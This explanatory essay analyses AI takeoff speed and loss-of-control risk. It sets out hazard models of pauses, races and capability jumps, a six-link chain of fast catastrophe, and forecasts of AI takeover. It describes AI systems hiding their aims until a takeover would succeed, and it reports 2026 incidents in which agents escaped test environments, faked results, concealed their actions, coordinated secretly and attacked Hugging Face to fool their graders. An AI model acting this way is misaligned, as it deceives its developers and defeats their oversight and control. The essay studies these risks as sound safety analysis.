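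The figure of 1.9 is the speed-up that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates to April 2024. *Over eight months of progress in two* (2026) attributes an advance about as large as the one in the table's last row to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR's own extrapolation was deliberately aggressive, so it included some acceleration, while the margin in the table includes none.

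Evaluators get less warning from a jump than from faster progress. If progress only speeds up, an evaluator who repeats the test every month will see the margin shrinking faster than expected and can warn people after the first or second repeat. With an eight-month jump, the monthly tests show no problem until the new model exists. Testing that model before its public release helps, but its developer may already have been using it internally for weeks. The test therefore has to happen during training or before the developer starts using the model.

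An evaluator could also ask for a larger margin. To guarantee six calendar months when progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace, the model would have to be 11.4 months of old-pace progress short of the dangerous ability. Allowing for an eight-month jump as well would raise the margin to 19.4 months. A developer that applied this rule would have to stop and strengthen its safeguards more than three times as far from the dangerous ability as one that trusted the trend.

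Erratic progress can also mean a stall, in which case the six-month margin might last for years and the developer would lose some money and time by being more careful than it needed to be. That possibility doesn't offset the danger of a jump, which would leave the developer running a dangerous system with safeguards meant for a weaker one and test results from that weaker model.

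## How speed and jumps enter a risk calculation

The margin $T$ covers one test and one dangerous ability. Comparing fast progress with slow progress requires adding up the danger along each entire path, and the totals depend on whether danger accumulates with time or with progress.

Running a capable model carries what Bostrom called *state risk*, which grows with time because a misaligned system in use gets repeated chances to act on its aims. Each advance also carries *step risk*, because a company that trains a stronger model doesn't yet know what it has made. If developers take twice as long to make the same gain in capability, state risk roughly doubles and step risk stays the same. Going slower therefore helps only if people learn something in the extra time that makes the remaining months or steps less dangerous.

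### Gan's model of takeoff

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, built this trade-off into a model of a single AI company. The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard at time $t$ is

$$\lambda(t) = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

Here $F$ is capability, which runs from 0 to 1, and $\dot F$ is how fast it is rising. The state hazard $h$ is danger per month, the step hazard $k$ is danger per unit of capability gained, and both are larger for more capable systems. $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding about 0.69 to it halves every later hazard. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard $H$, and the probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$. For example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives $H = 0.12$ and a probability of about 11 per cent.

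The takeoff begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Computing power doubles every six months. At full speed, the company uses half of it to make AI more capable, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest to serve customers. Better models also do research faster, so the pace of progress rises 28-fold over the 18-month takeoff. Capability takes 15 months to reach the halfway point and three more to cover the second half. Gan attributes three quarters of the danger to that second half. If the hazard stayed at its final level for another month, the chance of catastrophe in that month would be about 70 per cent. The chance over the full 18 months is 75 per cent.

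Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes them as judgements, not estimates. Gan also needed a figure for how well safety research works, which nobody has measured. To derive one, Gan used the AI Futures Project's guess that strict regulation would lower the 75 per cent to about 40 per cent. Gan treated that regulation as a 12-month pause at the start and calculated that, to produce this fall, a month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard.

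The model can't be evidence that a year's pause helps, because that is one of its assumptions. It is more useful for seeing how the benefit changes if safety research works less well or the pause comes later.

### When a slower takeoff is safer

One policy Gan examines cuts capability research to 7.7 per cent of computing power and raises safety research to 25 per cent, so the takeoff lasts 30 months. In every row below, Gan rescales the hazards so that the 18-month takeoff would carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

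| How well safety research works | Chance of catastrophe in the 30-month takeoff |
|---|---|
| As well as Gan's fitted value | 16% |
| As well, but half of what people learn stops applying by the end | 28% |
| Half as well | 40% |
| A quarter as well | 60% |
| Not at all | 80% |

In the last row, the slower takeoff is riskier than full speed because the company spends longer with dangerous systems and learns nothing from the extra time. Under the other assumptions the slower takeoff is safer, though by very different amounts.

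This policy does two things at once, and other papers in the same series help separate their effects. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), stretching the takeoff to 30 months while leaving safety research at 5 per cent lowers the risk from 75 to 47 per cent. In Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the company instead moves computing power from customers to safety research, most heavily at the start, and every capability still arrives on its original date. That lowers the risk from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent for someone who starts with a lower estimate. The comparison is rough because the amounts of safety research aren't identical, but it looks as if the company can achieve a good part of the risk reduction without slowing down.

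A limit on monthly risk can raise the total risk. Gan considers a ceiling of about 0.05 a month, enforced by slowing development whenever the hazard would exceed it. If safety research has a quarter of its fitted effectiveness, the ceiling delays the takeoff by more than four years and raises the chance of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Each month is safer than the worst months at full speed, but there are far more months. Thirty months at the ceiling would carry about a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe.

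Any schedule that meets the ceiling must also include a minimum amount of learning. Without any safety knowledge, simply running the final system would carry about 57 times the hazard that the ceiling allows, so the company has to learn enough to halve that hazard nearly six times. With all its computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity, and the total is about 17 months. If research works only half as well, the minimum is over 34 months, so a company with 30 months available can't meet the ceiling on any schedule.

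Gan reruns the model with a 36-month takeoff, which is slow by current forecasts, but resets the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 per cent risk. Most of the policy comparisons still hold at this length. Because the risk at full speed is set to the same value, these results don't show whether a naturally longer takeoff would be safer.

### When a pause is worth its months

A pause stops step hazard, since nobody is training anything stronger, but state hazard continues. Gan values one more month of pausing as

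$$v = mA - w$$

where $m$ is the safety knowledge gained in the month, $A$ is the cumulative hazard still to come, and $w$ is the hazard of running the present system for that month. At the start of the takeoff this is $0.086 \times 1.386 - 0.002$, or about 0.117. Nearly all the danger lies ahead and the present system is fairly harmless, so waiting costs almost nothing.

Later, $A$ shrinks and $w$ grows. With safety research at its usual level, the value of a month's pause turns negative just before month 16, because by then the system is dangerous to keep running and little of the climb remains for a pause to make safer. Moving the idle research computers to safety work delays that point by less than a month. A year's pause at the start, with those computers on safety work, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent.

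People sometimes argue for delaying the pause until models are better, because stronger models would make safety research more productive. Less of the knowledge gained later would also go out of date, because less progress would remain. Gan finds that either effect alone hardly changes the best date to start the pause. If research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff and half of the early knowledge stops applying, the best start moves to month 9. Even then, the later pause leaves a 27 per cent risk, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate one. That three-point reduction depends on pausing at the right moment, which would be hard to recognise at the time because half of the progress happens in the last three months.

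Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost 5 points, because the company's stock of computers keeps growing during the pause. When development resumes, the company moves through the dangerous levels faster than it would have otherwise, so it spends fewer months with each dangerous system. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13.

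This is the overhang from the first section, except that here it makes people safer. That is because, in Gan's equation, a given gain in capability carries the same step hazard whether it takes a year or an afternoon, provided people know the same amount. Gan points out that if hazard rose more than in proportion to speed, the rush after a pause could add risk. Most people who worry about overhangs probably have something like that in mind, so the model doesn't refute their concern.

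### A model small enough to check by hand

A simpler, invented model shows why the two kinds of hazard lead to different advice. Capability $c$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. Danger is proportional to $c$, and safety knowledge multiplies it by $e^{-ac}$, where $a$ is the total knowledge people have gathered by the time $c$ reaches 1. People learn at a constant rate, so doubling the time $c$ takes to reach 1 doubles $a$.

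If all the hazard is per step of capability, total risk (strictly, cumulative hazard) is

$$\int_0^1 c\,e^{-ac}\,dc = \frac{1 - e^{-a}(1+a)}{a^2}$$

If all the hazard is per month, each step adds more risk when it takes longer. The length of the climb is proportional to $a$, so the total risk is $a$ times as large, and the formula has $a$ instead of $a^2$ in the denominator.

| $a$ (proportional to the length of the climb) | Total risk, hazard per step | Total risk, hazard per month |
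|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.057 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

Slowing down always lowers the risk if the hazard is per step, but if it is per month, slowing a little raises the risk and slowing a lot lowers it. With per-month hazard, the risk is highest when $a$ is about 1.8, and a developer starting from $a = 1$ would have to take about three times as long to bring the total back below 0.26. Someone who thinks most of the danger comes from running systems could therefore reasonably oppose a short delay and support a long one.

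In the per-month column, the risk shrinks towards zero as $a$ does, so an instantaneous climb would appear perfectly safe because it leaves no time for anything to go wrong. This is absurd as advice, and it happens because the sum stops when $c$ reaches 1, although the finished system would still exist. Gan's main model also excludes risk after the takeoff, on the assumption that a top-level AI still under control could help align its successors. Readers who doubt this assumption have reason to give less weight to any reduction in risk that comes from a faster climb.

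### What a jump costs

Now suppose that $a = 4$ and capability leaps from 0.5 to 1 in one step. With per-step hazard, the smooth path over that stretch costs

$$\int_{0.5}^{1} c\,e^{-4c}\,dc \approx 0.020$$

On the sudden path, people face the whole stretch with only the knowledge they had at 0.5, so the exponential stays fixed at $e^{-2}$:

$$e^{-2}\int_{0.5}^{1} c\,dc \approx 0.051$$

The jump is about two and a half times as dangerous, but it also gets to the top sooner, so this comparison mixes suddenness with speed. We can separate them by holding capability at 0.5 for as long as the smooth climb would have taken and then letting it jump, so that both paths reach 1 on the same date. If everything people learn during the plateau applies to the new system, they face the jump with the full four units of knowledge, and the risk is $0.375 \times e^{-4}$, or about 0.007. That is roughly a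 third of the risk on the smooth path, because people finish studying before the dangerous part begins instead of while it is under way.

So a jump with the same average pace can be safer than a smooth climb, if old knowledge works on the new system. The cost rises quickly if some of it doesn't:

| Share of all safety knowledge that transfers across the jump | Cost of the jump after a plateau |
|---|---|
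| 100% | 0.007 |
| 74% | 0.020 (same as the smooth path) |
| 50% | 0.051 |
| 25% | 0.14 |
| None | 0.375 |

To break even, about 74 per cent of all lessons have to transfer. If only the plateau's lessons are in doubt and everything learned earlier still holds, about 47 per cent of the plateau's lessons have to transfer. If a tenth of what people know fails to apply even on the smooth path, the overall break-even point falls to about 67 per cent.

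Nobody knows how much knowledge would really transfer, and the exact thresholds come from an invented model. But the dependence on transfer is hard to avoid, because transfer multiplies the exponent. Losing half of four units of knowledge makes the jump more than seven times as dangerous, and the same fractional loss does more harm when people were relying more on accumulated knowledge. There is also reason to expect large losses when a jump follows a long plateau, because somebody has probably found a new kind of system, and the plateau's lessons came from the old kind.

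Gan's model also has a transfer problem, but there knowledge goes out of date according to how far capability has moved, and a sudden move loses no more than a gradual one of the same size. People who fear jumps make the stronger claim that intermediate systems let researchers notice which lessons are failing and replace them. The invented model assumes a version of that claim, because no knowledge is lost on the smooth path. Neither model offers evidence for that claim.

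Under per-month hazard, the jump itself adds no risk, however little transfers, because it takes no time. The plateau adds about 0.059, compared with about 0.079 for the smooth path, because people on the plateau spend that time with a weaker system. A case against sudden progress therefore depends on either step hazard or danger that continues after the jump.

### Adding a rival

The calculations so far let one developer choose its speed. Gan also models three companies competing for a commercial prize. Each gets the whole benefit of arriving earlier but counts only a third of the danger its own research adds. They race through the takeoff in 18 months, with the usual 75 per cent risk. A common rule chosen for their joint benefit would stretch it to 69 months and leave a risk of 6 per cent. If one company adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls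 to 57 per cent. (When full speed carries a 25 per cent risk, the common rule still lowers it to about 4.)

A policy that lowers one country's risk can raise global risk if a foreign rival is racing. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a second country that starts six months behind, learns partly by copying the leader, and does safety research half as productively. Ignoring the rival, the monthly risk ceiling lowers the leading country's own risk from 75 to 65 per cent. When both countries race, the global risk is 80 per cent, and imposing the ceiling on the leader raises it to 97 per cent. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff, when systems are most dangerous, and the rival's less protected systems almost catch up at that stage.

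A joint pause does much better, but how much better depends on what we assume happens after the first country completes its takeoff. If that somehow ends the danger from both countries, a two-year joint pause leaves a 7 per cent risk. If the other country continues its own takeoff, the risk is 79 per cent. Choosing the hazard functions carefully would not correct a mistake in this assumption.

### Six links in a fast catastrophe

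Hazard models fold all the ways of losing control into one number. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, takes the number apart for one case, a catastrophe that follows within minutes to a couple of weeks of a superintelligent agent's arrival. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, describes a chain of six links:

1. Somebody creates a superintelligent agent.
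2. The agent either knows enough to cause a catastrophe already, or doesn't.
3. If it doesn't, it learns the rest quickly.
4. It quickly turns that knowledge into control of something decisive, such as infrastructure or weapons.
5. Knowledge and control together are enough to make it capable of catastrophe.
6. It uses that capability destructively, and soon.

Luuk thinks disagreements about fast takeoff are about which link is implausible. This describes the people in the previous section quite well. Collier objects to the third link when he says that biological engineering may need long series of real experiments. LeCun's guardian assistants would break the fourth, and Garriga-Alonso's belief that current methods produce well-aligned models is mainly about the sixth. These people could all call themselves sceptics of fast takeoff while disagreeing about what to do, because each relies on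 a different link failing.

Luuk doubts the third link when the missing knowledge is physical, because even a very clever agent has to wait for tests to finish. In Luuk's simulations, an ideal agent that always chose the most promising hypothesis took about 95 times as long in a physical setting as in a digital one. That result largely follows from Luuk's assumption that each physical test is 100 times slower. Luuk concedes that the third and fourth links can both hold when the decisive target is software, since tests are fast and there may be no locked door or second signature in the way. The same is true when a dangerous machine already exists behind a weak barrier, because the agent has little left to learn.

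Together, the six links are sufficient for a fast catastrophe, but if one fails, a catastrophe could still happen by a slower route or by accident. The first link requires only that the agent exists, whether it came from a sudden jump or a long series of slightly better models, so expecting smooth progress doesn't by itself contradict any of the six.

Multiplying the links' separate probabilities gives the chance that they all hold only if the links are independent. The third and fourth links may not be, because an agent good enough to learn quickly may also be good at getting control. If each has a 50 per cent chance of holding, the chance that both hold is 25 per cent if they are independent, but 50 per cent if they always hold or fail together.

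Hazard models have a similar weakness, which can raise or lower the total. A risk of 3 per cent a month for 30 months adds up to 60 per cent if each month's risk is independent of the others. If the 3 per cent is instead the chance of a hidden flaw that would become apparent in the first month, the total stays at 3 per cent however long the wait.

Shared flaws in the safeguards raise the risk. In both Gan's model and the invented one, safety knowledge shrinks every danger in the same proportion, without limit. The slowest climb in the earlier table, with $a = 10$, has a per-step risk of 0.010. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that all the safeguards share a blind spot and do nothing, the average risk rises to about 0.034. Most of that comes from the blind spot, which an even slower climb would not remove unless people used the time to find the flaw.

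## Why smooth progress could still end in loss of control

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay made him the best-known defender of gradual takeoff, opened a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He means that AI systems would pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he thinks the odds of a takeover would be something like a coin flip.

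Christiano can hold both views because gradual progress rules out fewer disasters than it seems to. It can still end in loss of control in several ways, which require different conditions and different defences.

### Waiting until it would work

An AI system's abilities can rise smoothly while its behaviour changes suddenly. Yudkowsky argues that a system with unintended aims does best by cooperating until a takeover attempt would probably succeed. If it tried earlier and failed, its developers would retrain it or shut it down.

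Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system values a successful takeover at 100, continued cooperation at 60 and a failed attempt at 0. An attempt is then worth making only if its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If the first generation has a 5 per cent chance and each later one has 5 points more, twelve generations cooperate and the thirteenth tries to take over, with a 65 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance of success rises steadily, but anyone tracking only takeover attempts would see none before the thirteenth generation.

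This scenario requires a system that cares about distant outcomes, judges its own odds well and loses little by waiting. The last condition may not hold, because developers replace their models every few months and a model gains nothing by waiting for a successor that will want something else. Such a model might act despite poor odds, or never act. A developer also runs thousands of copies of a model, and a few might overestimate their chances and act too early, which would give people some warning. Twelve generations without an incident are therefore close to the worst case. But a clean record is weak evidence of good aims if a badly aligned system would have produced the same record.

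### A short lead on a steep slope

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a gradual takeoff can still give one project a decisive strategic advantage, because a lead of a few months is a bigger advantage when everyone is moving fast. If progress speeds up more than the lead in months shrinks, the leader gets further ahead in ability even as its rivals seem to be keeping up.

Suppose the pace of AI progress doubles every year, with no jumps, and the second-best project stays six months behind. At the start, that lag equals about 0.4 years of progress at the initial pace. After two years it equals 1.7 years, and after four years 6.8. Even if the second-best project got better at copying and cut the lag to two months by the fourth year, the leader would still be ahead by about 2.5 years of progress at the initial pace, six times its original lead.

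A lead of that size might be decisive in cyberattacks, where a better program can be used immediately, but might not be in anything that requires factories. Leads may also be hard to keep. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of the companies' algorithmic work. If such actors can do that, a rival government presumably can too.

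Theft of AI models would make it less likely that one company dominates the rest, but it would do little to keep AI under human control. A developer that stops because its newest model looks dangerous is in a worse position if somebody else is already running a stolen copy. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks theft is more dangerous than rivals catching up by their own efforts, because the developer suddenly has an equally advanced competitor that is less able to proceed safely. Two companies with equally capable systems also don't balance each other if both systems are misaligned and could gain by cooperating.

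### Safeguards that improve too slowly

The gap $G$ between capability and control can also widen without any jump or any lead. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the condition:

$$\frac{dC_{\text{AI}}}{dt} > \frac{dC_{\text{control}}}{dt} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{dG}{dt} > 0$$

This is true by definition, so it can't show that capability is outpacing control, as the paper acknowledges. Capability and control have no common scale, and rescaling two unrelated scores to run from 0 to 1 wouldn't create one. How fast the gap appeared to grow would depend on the chosen scales and weights. A single total could also hide a fatal weakness. For example, better filtering of chatbot answers could offset, in the score, having no way to revoke an agent's passwords.

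Even with a good scale, knowing whether the gap was growing or shrinking wouldn't be enough to tell whether people were safe, since a constant or shrinking gap may already be too large. Safety depends on whether the gap passes some critical value $G_{\text{crit}}$, at which the safeguards fail. The paper doesn't estimate that value, and it acknowledges that safeguards may become less reliable gradually, with no sharp boundary.

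The paper's other inequality is closer to something a company could measure. It compares the time between important changes to deployed systems with the time needed to assess a change and respond:

$$\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

If a company makes an important change every six months and needs five months to respond, its safeguards are up to date for one month in six. If changes start to come every two months and the response still takes five, two more changes arrive before the company has dealt with the first, and the safeguards are never up to date. This can happen even if each change is small. The lag does no harm if existing restrictions already cover the new system, or if the company holds the system back until the safeguards are ready. But competition makes holding back expensive, so changes that arrive faster than the company can respond are probably the more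 worrying case in practice.

### Giving control away

People can also lose control without any AI system trying to take over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes the fullest case for this. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI takes over those roles, these institutions have less reason to serve people, even if nobody intends that result.

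For example, a government that gets most of its revenue from taxing wages needs its citizens to be healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue instead comes from a few companies that run AI systems, it can neglect its citizens with little harm to itself. Those companies can then press for laws that let them automate more. A firm or country that refuses to join in falls behind, and each of these steps may look sensible to the person taking it.

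Delegation alone isn't loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost any realistic means of restoring their influence. As long as they can replace the systems, overrule them and change the rules, they can reverse a bad arrangement. But these abilities can decay through disuse. A hospital that has let AI schedule its operations for a year can go back to human schedulers fairly easily. After twenty years, the people who knew how to schedule operations will have retired, and the hospital may have grown too complicated for anyone to take over.

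More time helps with most of the other dangers, but it may worsen the danger of losing control gradually. Unlike a takeoff that lasts a week, one that lasts thirty years leaves time for better laws and safety research, but also for people to come to depend on AI and stop finding each new step alarming.

Delegation may matter soonest in AI development. BetaKit (2026) reports that Christiano predicts large parts of the process will soon be "extremely hard" for people to follow, so developers will rely on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems. If the reviewing systems are also misaligned, the two kinds of loss of control occur together, as people hand over the work voluntarily and those systems use their position to keep it.

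### Acceleration and misalignment in Christiano's case

Christiano used to expect much slower AI progress. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, he gave a 15 per cent chance by 2030, and a 40 per cent chance by 2040, of AI that could build a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that captures a star's energy. By November 2026, he thought there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if the industry didn't slow down. He says his most obvious mistake as a forecaster has been expecting progress to be slower than it was.

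Christiano (2026) explains the reasoning most clearly in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, a short statement from September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation and its safety committee. He gives two reasons for concern. The first is that AI systems may be doing all the work of AI research within several months to several years. He thinks the six months after that could bring more algorithmic progress than the near-decade since researchers invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The second is that developers use reinforcement learning to train agents to get as much reward as they can. Such an agent might undermine human control and cover its tracks because doing so earns reward, and he considers recent incidents evidence that this danger is more than theoretical.

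Each makes the other worse. Rapid progress makes alignment technically harder, and it raises the cost of failure because the systems quickly become more powerful. But nothing in the argument requires a jump. A decade's progress in six months could arrive in many small improvements, each produced by a slightly better set of AI researchers. (It might still be a fast takeoff on Christiano's own economic test. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output then doubled within a year, there would have been no four-year doubling beforehand.)

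In September Christiano put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over one year and 15 per cent over three. In November he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly above 10 per cent if developers raced ahead without precautions. This was reported in headlines as a forecast of about 10 per cent. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the September figure of 4 per cent was already proportionally closer to 10 per cent (two and a half times as large) than to 1 per cent (a quarter as large). Christiano says that all these numbers are subjective opinion, with no quantitative model behind them.

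According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he raised the odds of sustained acceleration from 50 per cent to about two thirds in two months, though he described the data as low-confidence. He cited AI's results in mathematics during October, which he thinks exceeded those of the previous decade, and evidence from Anthropic and METR that the pace of AI progress had roughly doubled in six to twelve months. Three METR researchers spent weeks at Anthropic looking at private data and reached a similar conclusion, but they couldn't publish the details, so outsiders can't check some of the most important evidence.

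Over a single year, acceleration and alignment matter equally to the risk of losing control. In a rough calculation, Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year and an illustrative 60 per cent chance that people lose control of it give a 20 per cent risk for the year, which fits his "significantly more" than 10 per cent. Better alignment that cut the 60 per cent to 6 would reduce the risk to 2 per cent, and so would slower progress that cut the one-in-three chance to one in thirty.

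Christiano told the Toronto audience that if progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think much faster. On that view, removing the acceleration would mostly delay the danger by a few years, which would reduce the risk only if people used the time to improve alignment or control. If developers could reliably align their systems, acceleration would still bring misuse, unemployment and dangerous concentrations of power, but an active AI takeover would be unlikely. Christiano is therefore worried about takeover because AI systems may be misaligned, and acceleration is mainly why he worries about 2027 in particular.

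The step from today's misbehaviour to a takeover is therefore the most important one to question. Christiano argues that an incident like the ones in 2026 could be very hard to recover from if the agents were far more capable. An agent that has seized control of its own grading might go on to compromise the company, and eventually much more, to protect what it has gained. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but suspects that many people doubt it. He says it might not happen because the agent could lose interest once it has its reward, decide that going further is too risky, or make a mistake that people notice in time. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry, is more sceptical. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, he accepts that AI could worsen cyberattacks and biological threats but sees no credible scenario for human extinction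 in the near term. His view doesn't quite contradict Christiano's claim, since people could lose control and survive.

### The warnings of 2026

The natural objection is that smooth progress gives people warning shots, and that they will then fix the problem or stop. Nobody had much evidence about whether people would respond this way before 2026, when many warnings suddenly appeared.

In May, METR published a report on AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 incidents from that report in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some broke out of test environments, faked results or tried to hide what they had done.

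The most serious incident became public in July. OpenAI had been testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible, and had meant to keep each agent isolated. Cotra (2026), one of three outside investigators, reports in *the hugging face attack surprised me* that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and formed large teams to work on cheating. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. The agents already had a way to get the answers to their tests, and most of those in the attack wanted to learn how to fool the program that would check their work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something.

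Ajeya Cotra, who has studied AI risk for years, had expected something much smaller. Six months earlier, a typical known case of cheating involved a single agent tampering with a test or looking up an answer. She felt this incident was more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with control of the AI company itself. She expects that within six months agents will be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation running inside such a company. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company kept giving them more of its work. This is a forecast about what agents will be able to do, and a takeover would still need many further steps.

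The incident shows that behaviour can change abruptly while ability improves smoothly. It is also evidence against the most patient kind of scheming, at least in these models. They pursued good scores in a way that was bound to attract attention eventually, and they made little effort to hide from people or wait for a chance to seize power.

OpenAI's agents had been breaking into systems for about two months before anyone realised, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI then let outside investigators in, but it set the terms and limited them to one week of the agents' activity and a few days in its offices. The investigators couldn't read so much material themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes them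 admitting that they might not have detected it if the model had lied to them. METR's chief scientist said the bigger problem was that the AI analysis tended to treat the rogue agents' own explanations as true.

Even so, the warning had some effect. OpenAI slowed some of its research, strengthened its security and monitoring, and published its own technical report. It also became more open about smaller failures. Fortune reported that by mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June.

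The best sign that developers can act before harm occurs came in late September, when Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. This is roughly what optimists about smooth progress predict. A model too weak to do great damage failed a test, and the developer held it back at some commercial cost. But that cost was modest, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. It is less clear what a company would do if the problem took two years to fix while its competitors kept going. Such tests also don't work on a model that behaves well only because it is being tested.

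Governments did less. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government health portal in June, and Information Age reported that the government didn't hear about it until September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman in the United States, called the Hugging Face attack unprecedented, but said he couldn't be sure because companies there could still choose whether to report such incidents. He backed two bills, one of which would set up independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Proposing a law within weeks is quick for a legislature, but a bill has no legal force until it passes.

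Governments may need a bigger shock, and Jeremie and Edouard Harris, brothers who advise the US government on AI risk, expect one. In *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, an interview with Shapira, they imagine a rogue AI incident that cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and kills two million. They think this would push the American and Chinese presidents to negotiate a slowdown directly, though they add that neither country can yet verify that the other has stopped. Smooth progress makes such a disaster more likely to come before an irreversible one, but it doesn't guarantee that there will be a warning disaster or that the means of enforcing a deal will be ready.

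Christiano wants developers to prepare for that moment now. He thinks they should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft, which he expects to take months and possibly up to a year. Otherwise, they might recognise a warning but find that stopping would let whoever had stolen their work take the lead. He admits few people share this view.

Warnings may also become harder to see as AI improves. In about 7 per cent of the records that Cotra's team examined, agents had disguised what they were doing, mostly in small tests that were fairly easy to spot. The agents were trying to deceive a scoring program, and Cotra thinks they could easily have done more to deceive people if that had been their aim. She isn't sure there will be another warning this clear before it is too late.

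## How often technology and AI trends have jumped

How reassuring smooth progress is depends partly on whether it will continue. Counting past jumps in AI and other technologies gives some evidence about that.

AI Impacts spent several years looking for sudden jumps in technology trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Katja Grace, 2020) reports that its researchers picked 38 trends that looked likely to contain jumps, from ship sizes to the firing rate of guns. They found ten jumps that each equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate.

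Nuclear weapons were the most extreme modern case. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful, which is two doublings. In 1945, nuclear weapons raised this to about 4,500 times as powerful, or eleven more doublings at once. AI Impacts estimates that this jump equaled around 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate.

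In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable increased the speed of sending a short message from New York to London by the equivalent of 2,085 years of progress at the previous rate. Until then, messages had gone by ship, which took over a week. But the cable needed 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship. There was therefore no jump in the speed of sending long documents. Similarly, nuclear weapons don't seem to have made explosive power clearly cheaper.

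Jumps of more than a century occurred in 32 per cent of the trends, at a rate of about one per thousand years of each trend's history. AI moves much faster than most of these technologies, so it probably makes more sense to measure how often jumps occur by the amount of progress than by the number of years. On average, 14 per cent of the progress in a trend came from such jumps. If human-level AI is an arbitrary point on a trend like these, there is about a one-in-seven chance that a jump of this size would carry AI past it. The true figure is probably lower, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

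Before AI Impacts finished this count, it judged a large jump near human-level AI unlikely. It had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years' progress, and it found no convincing reason to think AI was special. Grace later wrote that jumps had turned out to be more common than expected, though still not that common. The low base rate is therefore a somewhat weaker argument against a large jump than it first seemed, and the likelihood of one depends more on whether AI is special.

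### Reasons AI might be an exception

One reason to expect a jump is Yudkowsky's comparison of humans with chimpanzees. The two lineages separated recently in evolutionary terms, and a modest change in the brain seems to have made an enormous difference. AI Impacts replies that evolution was selecting for short-term physical and social success, not for science or engineering, and that humans may not be disproportionately better than their ancestors at what it selected for. Developers who aimed directly at engineering ability would probably get a mediocre engineer with a chimpanzee-sized brain well before they got a good one. Much of human success may also come from language and shared knowledge, which let a group achieve things no individual could.

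This is a good reply for abilities that developers train and measure, such as programming. It is less reassuring for abilities that emerge as by-products, which may include some that matter for loss of control, such as secretly coordinating with other agents.

Another argument is that intelligence might depend on one simple idea that nobody has found yet, and that finding it would bring most of the remaining progress in one step. AI Impacts answers that people have invented plenty of simple things and large jumps are still rare, so we would need some reason to think intelligence is unusually simple. That seems right, though nuclear weapons show how such a jump can happen. By the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, building one was already worth a huge effort, and the American government spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars on it.

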